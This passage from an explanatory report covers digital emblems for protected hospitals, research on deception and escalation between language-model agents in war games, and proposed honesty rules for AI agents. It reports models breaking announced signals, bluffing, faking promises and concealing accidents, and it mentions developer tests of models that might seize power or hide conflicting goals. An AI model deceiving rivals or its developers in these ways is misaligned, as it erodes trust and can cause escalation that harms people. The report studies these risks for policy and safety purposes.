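But the agent might steal a key. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft list of requirements for such systems, says that any method of authorisation must have a way to deal with stolen keys, such as cancelling them or letting credentials expire quickly. In an example Linker gives, the emblem lasts 31 days. If the endorsement covers only the hospital's own addresses, a thief also cannot use the hospital's key to mark a server elsewhere.

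### Why checking must stay secret

A hospital must not be able to tell when someone checks its digital emblem. Otherwise, attackers would reveal themselves by obeying the law, and careful ones would stop checking. Armies might even display emblems just to get early warning of attacks. D'Cunha and Vignati compare this with the physical emblem, which does not alert a hospital when someone looks at it.

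Publishing emblems in the DNS makes it harder to tell who is checking them, because computers look up names there all the time, often through shared servers. But the servers' operators may still see the request. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require every design to specify who could detect a check, and under what conditions.

Letting attackers check an emblem secretly makes a violation harder to prove afterwards. A hospital might keep evidence that its emblem was available at the time of the attack, but the check would not be secret if anyone other than the attacker had a record of the emblem being downloaded or verified. A prosecutor might then be able to show that the attackers could have known the server was protected, but not that they did.

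Hospitals must also be able to remove their emblems. The June 2026 draft required only that a later check find no emblem. Under the July version by Fainchtein and colleagues, nobody should be able to tell after removal that the emblem was ever there. That protects a hospital that no longer wants to be identified, but it conflicts with keeping evidence for a trial. Each design will have to specify when someone may still learn that an emblem existed. An attacker might copy an emblem and present it again after the hospital has removed it, which is another reason for emblems to expire quickly.

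### The standard and the ICRC project

The technical standard is at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that develops many of the internet's standards, has had a working group on digital emblems since July 2025. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, calls for three documents, strictly in order: the requirements, an overall architecture, and a method for finding and checking emblems through the DNS. The group had planned to issue a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025, but it published another revision in July 2026. The requirements document was then the only one the group had adopted, according to the IETF's list, and Linker's specifications were still individual proposals.

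In a proposal to the group, Reid (2026) noted that it was unclear how visitors would discover the domain names that carry emblems. Fainchtein and colleagues also noted that some systems that need protection may have no domain name.

The ICRC launched the second phase of its own digital emblem project on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing and refining the prototype, which the ICRC developed with ETH Zurich, will take several years. Several national Red Cross societies have already tried it. Pierre Krähenbühl, the ICRC's director-general, said at the launch that no recognised digital emblem yet existed, according to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026). In the new phase, the ICRC also has to work out who could certify that an organisation is humanitarian.

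Standards alone would not give the digital emblem legal force. States could add it to Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already describes a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a fourth protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that the existing rules on emblems, including states' duty to suppress misuse, would then apply fully to the digital version. Until then, it is doubtful whether forging a digital emblem breaks Article 38, and the same doubt applies to using a false ICRC email address.

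D'Cunha and Vignati point out that, even without a digital emblem, a party to a conflict violates IHL if it deletes or encrypts patient data or interferes with medical equipment.

### Does marking a hospital help attackers?

A machine-readable emblem may also help criminals and hostile states find a hospital's servers. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that an emblem can increase the risk of targeted attacks, so they want each organisation to be able to weigh that risk and remove the emblem.

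Gisel replied by citing the red cross, which states adopted in 1864. Some people might have feared then that marked ambulances would attract more fire than unmarked ones, he told Swissinfo, but "the opposite proved true".

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the people who saw a marked ambulance in the nineteenth century were mostly soldiers under officers who could punish them. A criminal gang can search for emblems across many countries automatically, and may prefer hospitals because hospitals are desperate to restore their systems. An emblem is also unlikely to restrain the attackers that humanitarian organisations face. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, says these include both criminals who demand ransoms from anyone and states that oppose the organisations' work.

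But such attackers already find their targets without an emblem. In May 2026, for example, a breach at the World Food Programme exposed sensitive data on about 600,000 households in Gaza. Attackers would learn little from an emblem on a large hospital whose servers carry its name, but they could learn much more from one on a small clinic whose server has an anonymous address. Such a clinic might reasonably decide not to display an emblem.

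The emblem therefore helps most to prevent mistaken attacks on hospitals, whether by people who want to obey the law or by software that selects targets automatically. Duguin calls it "a good solution" but wants organisations to use other defences as well. He also warns that its cost is not yet known and that some organisations may be unable to adopt it.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature shows who made a claim, not whether the claim is true. Linker requires issuers to mark only systems used solely for protected purposes, but the visitor's software cannot check whether a marked system meets this requirement. If an army secretly controlled its drones from a marked hospital server, the emblem would still pass every test.

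The authority that endorses a claim may also be lying. A government at war can endorse its own military hospitals, so it could also endorse a hospital that does not exist. In the case of the false medical convoy, a signature could stop an army from using a real aid organisation's identity, but a government could still sign for trucks that it knew were full of loitering munitions.

False claims are at least easier to trace when they are digitally signed. Anyone can paint a red cross on a truck, but ADEM requires organisations to record their main keys in public logs, so they cannot easily deny having used them. If a government's fraud is discovered, its enemies can stop trusting that government's key without rejecting every digital emblem. Real hospitals that relied on the same key would then no longer be trusted either, much as soldiers who really want to surrender suffer when others in their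 army fake it. An endorsement from a second authority would reduce that risk.

Authentication also cannot show whether people and places without a key are protected. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos instead of the red cross. Under customary law, a hospital marked with such a logo deserves the same protection, provided that an attacker can reasonably understand what it means. A hospital also remains protected if its emblem expires or its server loses power. Although software can treat a valid emblem as a reason to stop, it must not take a missing one as permission to attack.

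Likewise, a badly wounded soldier on the ground may have no beacon and be unable to raise his hands, yet Article 41 still protects him if an attacker ought to recognise his condition. A weapon that spared only people with an authenticated signal would be hard to fool, but it would attack protected soldiers like him.

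## Which deceptions between AI agents make a conflict escalate?

A digital signature can prove that a ceasefire offer comes from the enemy's government, but not that the government means to keep the ceasefire. AI agents that run part of a conflict, or advise the people who do, will have to judge whether such offers are sincere, and they may make false ones. How much damage a lie does probably depends on what it is about.

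### Hiding, bluffing and faking restraint

An agent can hide its strength or position, for instance by concealing a missile site. It can bluff about its resolve by threatening an attack it does not intend to make. Or it can fake restraint by announcing a truce, a stand-down or an offer to talk while it prepares to attack.

These categories do not match the legal ones. Hiding and bluffing are normally ruses, while faking restraint can be perfidy, as in a false surrender followed by an ambush. But a government that attacks after saying it is sending its tanks home has made no claim about legal protection, so its lie is probably a ruse too.

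The three deceptions differ in what a rival is likely to do after discovering them.

| Deception | Likely response once discovered | Honest message that loses credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding strength or position | Search harder and assume that more is hidden | "We have no forces there" |
| Bluffing about resolve | Discount later threats | A real warning |
| Faking restraint | Stop holding back | A real offer to stop fighting |

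### Why false restraint should be the most dangerous

A game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) helps to explain the danger. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. Each agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it does nothing while the other attacks.

Suppose that agent A promises to hold back and then attacks. In a conflict that continues afterwards, the damage could build up like this:

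1. Agent B has to decide whether to believe the promise. If B attacks anyway, the worst it can get is a war that both sides started.
2. B believes A and does nothing. A attacks, and B gets the worst result. B would have done better to ignore the promise, so it has paid for its restraint.
3. Later, A sincerely offers to stop. B now wants stronger evidence, like the soldier who has seen too many false white flags, and refuses.
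4. A expects the refusal. Holding back would only expose A to another attack, so A keeps fighting too.

Both agents would now prefer peace, but neither can make a believable offer. Other states that saw the betrayal may also become more suspicious.

Hiding and bluffing usually leave more ways to avoid escalation. An army that discovers hidden tanks can send up more drones without the enemy's help. An exposed bluff mainly hurts the bluffer, although it can be disastrous if the rival then ignores a real warning.

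This ranking faces a serious objection. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can end up fighting because each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to misrepresent them. On this account, hiding and bluffing are among the classic causes of war, and they may start more wars than faking restraint does. The case against faking restraint is therefore stronger once a war has begun, because it makes the war harder to stop. Even then, another false truce changes little if neither enemy believes anything the other says.

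### Nuclear crises between language models

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which language models played eight nations in a simulated 14-day crisis. All the models escalated at first, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models.

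Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded what models announced separately from what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

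Payne counted an announcement as kept if the action was within 50 points of it. By this measure, GPT-5.2 kept its announcements on 75% of turns, Claude on 72% and Gemini on 50%. On the other turns, Claude more often did more than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 more often did less. Gemini did more about as often as it did less.

The 50-point rule misses some lies. Formal protests score 3 and border incursions score 50, so a model that announced a protest and then sent troops across the border would count as keeping its word. The steps between the nuclear options are as large as 150 points, so a model that goes one step further than it announced usually counts as having broken its signal.

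This weakens one of Payne's most striking findings. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than announced in 60 to 70% of the higher-level ones. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But the scale makes low-level announcements easier to keep. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by the action taken, and an unusually aggressive action is more likely than a mild one to exceed the announcement that preceded it. Claude may still have had such a strategy, but the percentages make the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

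At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random accident built into the simulation escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Only 27% of the 285 conditional threats were followed by a turn on which the rival stepped down.

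### How rivals responded to broken signals

Models rated each other's credibility as they played. Rivals called the short-term signals of Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half the time, and Gemini's about a fifth of the time. The rivals had a record of recent broken signals, but Payne found that they did not adapt to Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled. In one game, GPT-5.2 attributed this habit to "poor self-calibration" rather than deceit in its written assessment.

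Empty threats had more violent consequences. In one game, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2 had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons only gradually. Gemini took the warnings as cover for a coming strike and launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. However, both sides had already been told in the scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive.

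In another game, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear attack on turn 18 but made only a conventional one. Gemini concluded that its rival was bluffing and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. The case fits the danger of bluffing better than the danger of faking restraint, because GPT-5.2 made an empty threat on turn 18, not a false promise of peace, and did what it announced on turn 19. Payne, however, describes a model that exploited its reputation for restraint.

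Gemini could not have seen the turn-19 announcement in time, because each announcement reached the rival only on the next turn, together with the action. A false announcement could damage the sender's reputation, but it could not trick the rival into holding back on the turn it described. Payne's games therefore leave out the deception that is central to false restraint.

They also contained no real truces that a false one could have discredited. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, including one that involved proposing a ceasefire, but no model chose any of the eight. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

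Concealing accidents may also have made some crises worse. Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. The instructions invited that side to consider telling its rival, but no model did, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. An admission might have helped if the rival had believed it, which is less likely when a side has repeatedly acted against its own signals.

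Credibility was not enough to prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear options by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they illustrate that an agent can be honest about its aggression, and that an opponent who believes it may have a reason to strike first.

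### Ceasefires and messages in other war games

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) provides better evidence on ceasefire offers. Fifteen models played 54 two-player matches on a board where each side could see only part of the other's forces. Rivals accepted 3 of the 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of the 14 peace offers.

The rules largely explain the refusals. A ceasefire stopped conventional attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, which then required more uranium. Accepting could give the enemy time to finish a bomb, so a sensible player might refuse even an enemy that had never lied. Peace ended the match in a draw worth one point, while a win was worth three. The low acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence about whether past deception had destroyed trust.

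Ricci also measured concealment and bluffing. When models built a missile silo, only 14% of their accompanying messages mentioned anything nuclear, whereas they announced their tanks in 41% of the turns in which they built them. Late in the match, 28% of messages from losing models contained a threat or boast, compared with 27% from winners. Ricci counted these by keyword, so some threats may have been sincere, and a model that didn't mention its silo may simply have written about something else.

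The only accepted peace offer included a small lie. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, when it had 24. GLM 5.2 was far behind, found the threat credible and accepted the draw. Exaggerating its strength helped DeepSeek to end the conflict, though the lie may not have mattered much, because DeepSeek would probably have had the missing unit soon.

Chupilkin tested messages more directly, in 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The games came in four versions, with 80 games of each. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in an attack. This fell to 42.5% when the agents could exchange non-binding messages. Some agents used the messages to build trust. In one game, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round ahead.

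The fall in wars came entirely from games in which both agents attacked, which dropped from 27 to 7. Games in which only one attacked rose slightly, from 25 to 27. At most one of those 27 attacks could have betrayed a promise the other agent had received, because 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period, before either agent had read a message. The agents that held back may have done so because they expected to be able to talk, and some of their rivals attacked anyway. A false offer of peace would exploit the same willingness to hold back, but this game ended at the first attack, so it could not be used to test whether the victim would trust a later offer.

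### Broken promises and later cooperation

Researchers can see what happens after a broken promise only if the agents keep playing. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of six different games. In each round, an agent privately wrote a plan, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and chose an action. It then rated every other agent's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

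In one of the games, five diners order separately but split the bill equally. Each is tempted to order the expensive dish because the others pay most of the extra cost. Each earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, about 90% of the first-round announcements were false, because the agents promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their average trust rating had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. But they still earned only 2 points each, because they had become honest without cooperating. The lies hadn't destroyed any earlier cooperation, since the agents had never ordered the cheap dish.

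Llama behaved differently because it tended to act as if the others would keep their promises. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other promise.

Llama's restraint left it worse off, as B's does in the second step of the argument above, but Llama did not start refusing later offers. If the victim never becomes suspicious, false restraint leads to continued exploitation rather than a wider fight. The danger of escalation depends on agents remembering a betrayal and changing their behaviour.

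A high rate of broken promises can also be harmless. Agents in all-Llama groups broke 98% of their promises in the dinner game, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the full reward for cooperating. The equivalent in a conflict would be threatening an attack and then holding back.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the same research group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games and found that they broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the promises, so a model that broke one had not necessarily set out to deceive anyone. In *When Agents Lie*, where the agents made their own promises, their private plans already described more than 90% of the breaches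 in the games with the most promise-breaking. Even so, Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The single-round games also could not test whether cooperation could recover after a broken promise.

False restraint also requires a rival that can be persuaded. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal set before the First World War. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The same small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, so the result may not hold for stronger models. The test measured only whether the other powers became less hostile,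 not what happened if Turkey then attacked them.

### Did deception cause the escalation?

None of these studies can answer that question. In Payne's games, each model chose both its announcements and its actions. A model prone to escalate would tend to go further than it had announced, so broken signals and high escalation would appear together even if the broken signals had no effect on the rival. Payne does not compare how rivals acted after broken and kept signals. The published game records should make that comparison possible, but the games with more broken signals may differ in other ways.

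The instructions may have contributed more to escalation than the deception did. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different stories, including a threat to the leader's regime and a nuclear attack expected within hours, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time pressure. In all the games, the side that took the more aggressive action normally gained territory. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable.

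Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that they would lie or escalate as often if the instructions described calmer leaders and rewarded compromise.

Other experiments also show that small changes in the set-up can have large effects. When Chupilkin told agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to encourage aggressive play, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that told a unit to stay put fell from 59% to 24%. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes a test in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

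It is also unclear how far the results apply to deployed systems. A military AI agent would normally work with human officers, under legal restrictions and with much more information, and its mistakes could kill people. The models may treat a fictional crisis as a game to win. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates of promise-breaking as estimates for deployed systems, and the same caution applies to the rates of nuclear use in Payne's games. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced most of those tested.

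### An experiment that would compare the three deceptions

None of these studies compares false restraint with hiding and bluffing under the same conditions, but a fairly cheap experiment could. The AI agent under test would play against a scripted rival in a game where both sides gain more from lasting peace than from fighting. Messages would arrive before each move, so that a false promise could influence the move.

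Early in the game, the rival would attack. Researchers would assign each game at random to one of four versions:

- the rival hides the forces that it uses in the attack;
- it threatens a much larger attack than it makes;
- it announces a stand-down and then attacks;
- it announces the attack truthfully.

The attack would do the same damage in every version, so that differences in the victim's hostility couldn't be explained by differences in its losses. Five turns later, the rival would make a sincere ceasefire offer, using the same words each time. The researchers would record whether the victim accepted and how much force it used in the following turns. A new rival could then make the same offer, to test whether the victim's distrust had spread to other rivals.

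If the argument about false restraint is right, agents should accept the ceasefire least often after a false stand-down. If they accept equally often in all four versions, the attack itself probably matters more than the lie. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40% would require about 100 games per version, or 400 for each model, which is slightly more than the 320 that Chupilkin ran in total.

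Researchers should also repeat the experiment without national leaders or nuclear weapons, using the same choices and rewards. If the difference between the versions disappeared, the role-play would be a likely explanation.

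## What rule against perfidy could AI agents be held to among themselves?

The ban on perfidy covers only lies about protection under IHL, and only if a person intended the betrayal. AI agents may also hold back because of other signals, such as an announcement that drones are standing down or a message that a cyber operation was an accident. Rival states' systems may exchange such signals in peacetime, when most of IHL does not apply. A separate rule for agents could copy the structure of Article 37 and change its contents. Agents could still hide and mislead, but they could not fake any signal on a short list.

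Treaties can't bind AI agents and courts can't punish them, so the governments and companies that deploy agents would bear the duties. These deployers could accept the rule in a treaty, in an informal agreement or on their own, and then build it into their systems. Existing law would still apply to the people involved.

### What the rule would require

The rule could have four provisions:

1. An agent may not send a listed signal that is false.
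2. If a signal stops being true, the sender must cancel it and let an agreed notice period pass before attacking, unless the other side attacks first.
3. An agent that receives a listed signal must show the restraint that the list attaches to it, unless it has strong evidence that the signal is false.
4. All other deception stays under existing law.

Like the ban on misusing the red cross, the first provision would apply even if nobody was harmed and nobody meant to deceive. The definition of AI-to-AI perfidy in White, Kwik and Velenczei's Lieber Institute article is narrower on both points. Because the first provision would cover more accidents, it should carry milder penalties.

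The second provision distinguishes a truce that has ended from a sham truce. Suppose an agent announces a stand-down at noon and promises 30 minutes' notice before it resumes attacks. Attacking at 12:10 would break the rule, but cancelling the stand-down at 12:10 and attacking at 12:45 would not. Nobody has to find out what the agent or its operators intended. The announcement would also have to say what the sender will stop doing, since an army could otherwise use the pause to move its launchers closer.

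### Which signals belong on the list?

The rule should cover a signal if rivals hold back because of it, they can at least partly check it, and someone can trace abuse of it to the sender. The table applies these tests to five candidate signals.

| Signal | Does restraint rest on it? | Can the receiver check it? | Can anyone trace abuse? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truce or stand-down | Yes | Partly: sensors show whether forces have stopped, but not whether they will resume | Yes, if the sender attacks without notice | Yes |
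| Offer to negotiate | Only if the rival pauses for the talks | No | Rarely, because sincere talks also fail | Only a promised pause or safe passage |
| Distress or malfunction alert | Yes | Poorly at the time, better afterwards | Only with access to the sender's records | Yes, with conditions |
| Claim to be human | Only if it implies that people are on board | Poorly from a distance | Often, from wreckage or a captured machine | Only a claim that people are on board |
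| Claim to be neutral | Yes | Yes, if the neutral party can confirm it | Usually, unless someone stole the neutral party's key | Yes |

An offer to negotiate fails the second test because a government can talk partly to gain time and still accept a good deal, so punishing insincere offers would punish most diplomacy. But a promise not to shoot at the other side's negotiator is easy to observe, and talks can hardly start without it.

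An agent that poses as a human officer on the radio is usually attempting an ordinary ruse, because being human does not by itself protect anyone from attack in war. In a peacetime confrontation, however, whether a vehicle has a crew matters a great deal. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says these manoeuvres would have violated an agreement between the two countries if the drone had carried a crew. A drone that falsely reported people on board could exploit a rival's reluctance to kill them, and real crews would be less safe once the rival found out.

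The malfunction alert is the riskiest candidate, because a government could order an attack and then blame a software fault. The list should therefore require the sender to switch off the system's weapons or move it away, warn the rival about anything else the fault might affect, and hand over records afterwards. An aggressor could still lie, but it would have to stop the attack to do so. The alert is worth the risk because a rival may treat an unexplained accident as deliberate, as the models in Payne's simulations did.

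### When does honesty pay?

A simple calculation shows how often someone must catch abuse for the rule to hold without other penalties. Suppose that being trusted is worth 1 to an agent in every round, and that the next round always counts 0.95 as much as the present one. The future value of trust is then

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19.

Suppose also that an agent gains 10 once by faking a signal but permanently loses everyone's trust if caught. If *q* is the chance of being caught, the agent loses 19*q* on average by faking, so honesty is better only if 19*q* is more than the 10 gained. That requires *q* to be above about 53%. The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught.

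These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the threshold moves. If an agent values the next round at less than about 0.91 times the current one, the future is worth less than 10 to it, and it gains from abuse even if detection is certain. An agent that expects the conflict to end soon, or expects its operators to replace it, may value the future that little. The threshold also depends on the gain from abuse, and a false stand-down that wins a war could be worth far more than 10.

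Mistaken accusations also weaken the rule, because an agent that will probably lose its reputation anyway has less reason to protect it. If an honest agent has a 1% chance of being wrongly condemned in each round, the required detection rate rises from 53% to about 64%. If the chance is 5%, the future value of an honest record falls to about 9.7, which is less than the gain from a single fake, so no detection rate is high enough to deter it. Permanent exclusion therefore needs careful investigation, and a milder penalty may be better when the evidence is ambiguous.

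*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for CNAS, an American defence think tank, describes the ban on perfidy as a "self-enforcing" rule, meaning that breaking it is against an army's own interests. The calculation suggests that this is true only if the cheat cares about the future, has a good chance of being caught, and cannot escape its reputation.

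### Starting again under a new name

An operator can escape an agent's bad reputation by deleting the agent and starting a copy with a new name and cryptographic key. If other agents trust the newcomer at once, the penalty for being caught falls from 19 to the price of the new identity. At a price of 0.1, abuse still earns 9.9 even if it is caught every time. Even perfect detection leaves abuse profitable unless a new identity costs at least 10.

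One remedy is to make newcomers wait *n* rounds before anyone honours their signals. A caught agent that returns under a new name then loses 19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). To deter abuse, the wait must be at least 15 rounds if detection is certain, and at least 24 if the chance of detection is 75%. Honest newcomers have to wait too, and a 15-round wait loses them more than half the value of being trusted. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), a study of online reputation, found more generally that cooperation requires some distrust of newcomers when names are easy to replace.

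Even a waiting period fails if operators can prepare identities in advance. A state could register 100 agents in peacetime, let them behave well for a year, and then use them up one at a time. A waiting period is also unacceptable for signals the law already protects, because an ambulance is entitled to protection on its first day.

Attaching the reputation to the owner would be better. Suppose a state runs 20 agents, each of which gains 1 per round from being trusted, and one proven fake makes rivals distrust them all. The state then risks 380 to gain 10, so a detection rate of about 3% is enough to deter a fake. If all 20 agents fake a signal at once, the gain rises to 200 and the threshold returns to 53%. But 20 fakes are harder to hide than one. If each had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one would be about 88%.

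When agents share a reputation, honest ones are punished along with dishonest ones, but the law limits that punishment. An army that catches the enemy faking surrenders must still spare soldiers who really surrender. It may stop extending courtesies that the law does not require, such as accepting automatic stand-down messages without confirmation from an officer. The loss of trust used in the calculation is therefore a proper penalty for misusing some signals on the list, but not for misusing a white flag or a red cross.

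### The Incidents at Sea agreement

Rival armed forces have kept a similar rule before. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. According to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft. It also requires ships manoeuvring near each other to use accepted international signals, and provides for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. The navies report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to discuss them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

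A pilot who simulates an attack pretends to be about to fire, which is close to the reverse of perfidy, where a soldier pretends that he will not. Both can cause a disaster because the other side may have only seconds to respond. The agreement therefore suggests that a peacetime list of banned acts should also include some bluffs, in particular aiming weapons at a rival's crewed ship or aircraft. Such a ban would make little sense in wartime, because an enemy who expects an attack has not relaxed his guard.

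The agreement did not depend on permanently excluding a side accused of violating it. In April 1980, the United States accused the Soviet navy of eight violations involving the *Harlan County*, an American ship that was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim that the agreement had been broken, and that the meeting was meant for handling such complaints. The Americans attended but declined most of the entertainment.

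In 1983 John Lehman, the U.S. Navy secretary, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment had come up at a meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had changed the way their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He spoke for one side, and other changes in the rivalry may explain part of the decline. The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea.

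The conditions were more favourable than they would be for AI agents. Two professional navies met repeatedly, and every ship had a name, a flag and a captain. A complaint and an awkward meeting could also be enough to stop a navy from harassing ships, because harassment gains it very little, whereas a false stand-down might win a battle.

### An agreement on autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near a rival's forces, and might include a hotline. They argued that the rules should cover behaviour because outsiders can see what a drone does but cannot inspect its programming. The notice period in the proposed rule is also something outsiders can observe.

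They were more cautious about having machines signal how autonomous they are with lights, paint or radio. Such markings are optional, so they are useful only if states have strong reasons to display them truthfully. A state might mark a remotely controlled drone as autonomous to make a threat look automatic, or mark an autonomous drone as remotely controlled to make a rival less careful.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, sorts possible commitments by whether a rival could verify them. A rival can observe a drone's position, movements, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons, but cannot readily tell whether it is under remote control, what its emergency instructions are, or who owns it. A rule on stand-downs would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule on honest claims about autonomy. Uncertain ownership is a serious problem for any system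 of shared reputations and a strong reason to require signed identities.

Shugart also recommends giving uncrewed systems a way to signal that their operators have lost control of them, much like the malfunction alert. His draft would let either side exempt its systems from most of the measures at any time. That may help attract signatories, but an agent must not be able to announce a stand-down and then declare itself exempt, so signals already sent would have to remain binding until the notice period had passed.

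In September 2026 the United States and China took a small step in this direction by agreeing to hold talks on advanced AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving it. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two leaders agreed in late November that humans must make major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work.

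An incident hotline would be a natural first place for a narrow honesty rule. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline. A government could use it to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. If either government used the hotline even once to disguise a deliberate attack, the other would have little reason to believe the next call. The two could therefore promise never to lie on it, without promising anything about what they say elsewhere.

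Someone on the receiving side must also answer. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officers would speak before their leaders had settled on a response, which could take days. An automatic message could arrive within seconds, but it would help only if the receiving side had decided beforehand what to do with it.

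### A phrase that marks the truth

AI developers face a related problem with their own models. They constantly test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to doubt anything it reads, including a sincere offer. In 2025 Lukas Finnveden proposed a solution in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. A developer would choose a phrase, the "honesty string", and promise never to lie to a model when the phrase is present. The promise would not cover training text gathered from the internet. The developer would also block outsiders from using the phrase and never mislead a model about what the phrase was.

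Finnveden kept the promise narrow for safety reasons. Developers need to see how a model behaves when it seems to have a chance to seize power, and they may need to mislead it about the security measures around it. Two other parts of the proposal do not depend on the phrase. Developers would not fake the kinds of deal they may one day want to offer sincerely, such as paying a model to reveal that its goals differ from theirs. They would also try to compensate models that suffered by helping them, especially those they had deceived.

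Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into a draft policy for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators could use a pair of "honesty tags". The company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log every quarter and publish a report. The draft also protects employees who report violations. Apart from training text, it allows lies between the tags only when testers are working with a model that has to withstand every possible input and that the company has trained not to trust the tags.

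Both documents are proposals, and neither reports a test of whether models would believe the promise. Finnveden mentions one encouraging precedent, an experiment on whether a Claude model would accept a deal to reveal that its goals conflicted with its training. The researchers kept their main commitments to the model, but they had also given it false information about its situation, and Finnveden suggests adding a disclaimer in future.

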